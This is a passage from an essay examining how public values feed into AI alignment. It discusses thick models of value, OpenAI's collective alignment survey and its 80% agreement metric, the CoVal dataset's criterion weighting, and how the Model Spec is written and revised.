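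The paper argues that neither lists of preferences nor plain text can carry values through these levels. A preference records that someone ranks free speech above content moderation, but not her reason, which might be that she thinks free speech helps people find the truth. Two groups with opposite rankings then seem to differ only in taste, although they have reasons they could argue about. Plain text can include those reasons, but also slogans and passing wishes. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, of which values cards are one example. These models restrict what can count as a value, roughly as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence.

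Knowing people's reasons does make compromise easier. If the volunteers who want to skip distant areas say they are worried about fuel, someone can offer to pay for it. But restricting what counts as a value also favours one side in some disputes. *Full-Stack Alignment* aims to separate things most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from fads and addictions. Suppose a volunteer insists that the van must never go out half empty. The engineer classes this as efficiency, a means to feeding more people. But the volunteer grew up in a house where wasting anything was shameful, and she thinks waste is wrong in itself. Only she can say whether avoiding waste is one of her values, and if the format has already excluded it, she loses the argument before it starts. The paper leaves people and communities to choose which values to hold, and it describes its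 approach as still mostly theoretical.

### What a thousand people were asked

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. It reports that participants, who had not read the Spec, largely agreed with it. For each of 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, participants ranked four possible answers by their own preferences. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

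The 80% therefore measures agreement between a model's inferences from a document and people's reactions to examples. If it counts pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%. It may also overstate agreement with the Spec itself. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. A model that ignored the Spec and picked the answers people tend to like might have done well too. OpenAI could test for this by giving the model no Spec, or one with some rules reversed, and measuring how far agreement fell.

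Asking about examples still has an advantage, because people can judge four answers to a request more reliably than they can predict what a long document implies. Participants disagreed with the Spec mainly about limits on speech, such as those on political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept whatever raised the agreement score. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

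Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording, and others changed a principle. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. The reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging single answers. For example, someone might accept a chatbot writing one persuasive political message without considering the effect of ten million, each aimed at a particular reader. Participants likewise judged erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model.

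These are good reasons for caution, and they would have been worth sharing with the participants, who might have changed their minds. But OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to them, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It says the only way to find out is to ask people directly about a proposed change and its effects on the model. A participant might approve of a new clause as a fair settlement, endorse it as her own view, or be surprised to learn that her rankings had led to it.

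### Criteria in people's own words

The same study, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also collected people's reasons. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. The cleaned data cover 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. These criteria are closer to a statement of values than a ranking is, because a reader can see what somebody wanted and argue with it.

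To score an answer, the researchers add up the criteria it meets. Each one counts for

average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it).

Suppose sixteen people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of +5. With sixteen raters, the average is multiplied by 2, so the criterion counts for 10. One participant writes her own criterion and rates it +9. Nobody else sees it, so her rating is multiplied by 1 and her criterion counts for 9, nearly as much as the ready-made one. If the researchers had added up the ratings, the ready-made criterion would have won by 80 to 9, and if they had used plain averages, hers would have won by 9 to 5. Hitzig and colleagues say that no single way of combining the ratings is correct.

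People's criteria often conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for Islamic context and another ruled out religious commentary unless the user had asked for it. The full version of the data keeps both. A shorter version, meant to be coherent, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that a language model, with some human review, has judged compatible. In the Senegal case, it leaves out both criteria about religion but includes one that calls for mentioning how polygyny affects gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

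It doesn't always remove the conflict, either. One parent asked for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". Under the short list, the model must avoid expressing personal opinions, but must also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many parents would call an opinion. Two GPT-5 models got full marks on both instructions, although one offered a script for families whose faith teaches that sex belongs in a marriage between a man and a woman.

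The researchers tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, while the crowd's overall ranking of a pair matched the scores about 75% of the time. The scores thus describe the crowd better than its individual members, as one would expect of a compromise. Participants were again ranking answers, so the test didn't measure whether they approved of the four criteria chosen to represent them.

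### Who decides now

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) compares AI alignment with lawmaking, where people can comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. It finds that current alignment methods allow no meaningful public participation, with few exceptions, for which it cites the experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's experiment had a modest effect on its products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from the public's constitution about respecting disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution for Claude. It said it had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on the draft, whereas the experiment had asked a thousand members of the public to respond to statements.

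OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the document. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a cross-company group approves the final version. Changes regularly come from public feedback, problems that staff find, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says that feedback forms, published criticism and studies like the one in 2025 have led to many changes. It has also found that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. Colleagues at one company presumably start closer together than the public does. But the charity's volunteers argued about "fair" for months before anyone mentioned the number 2, which suggests that writing down the trade-offs precisely is useful for other groups too.

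OpenAI also reduces the need for compromise by making much of the Spec a set of defaults. A user who dislikes the model's tone, or wants an argument for one side only, can ask for something else. Two people who disagree can then each get the behaviour they prefer, which the charity can't offer with one van. Defaults still matter, because many people never change them. Some rules, such as those against helping with weapons or other serious harm, apply to every user, so people who disagree about them must accept the same version. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules with higher authority, so people have the least influence over the rules they can't opt out of.
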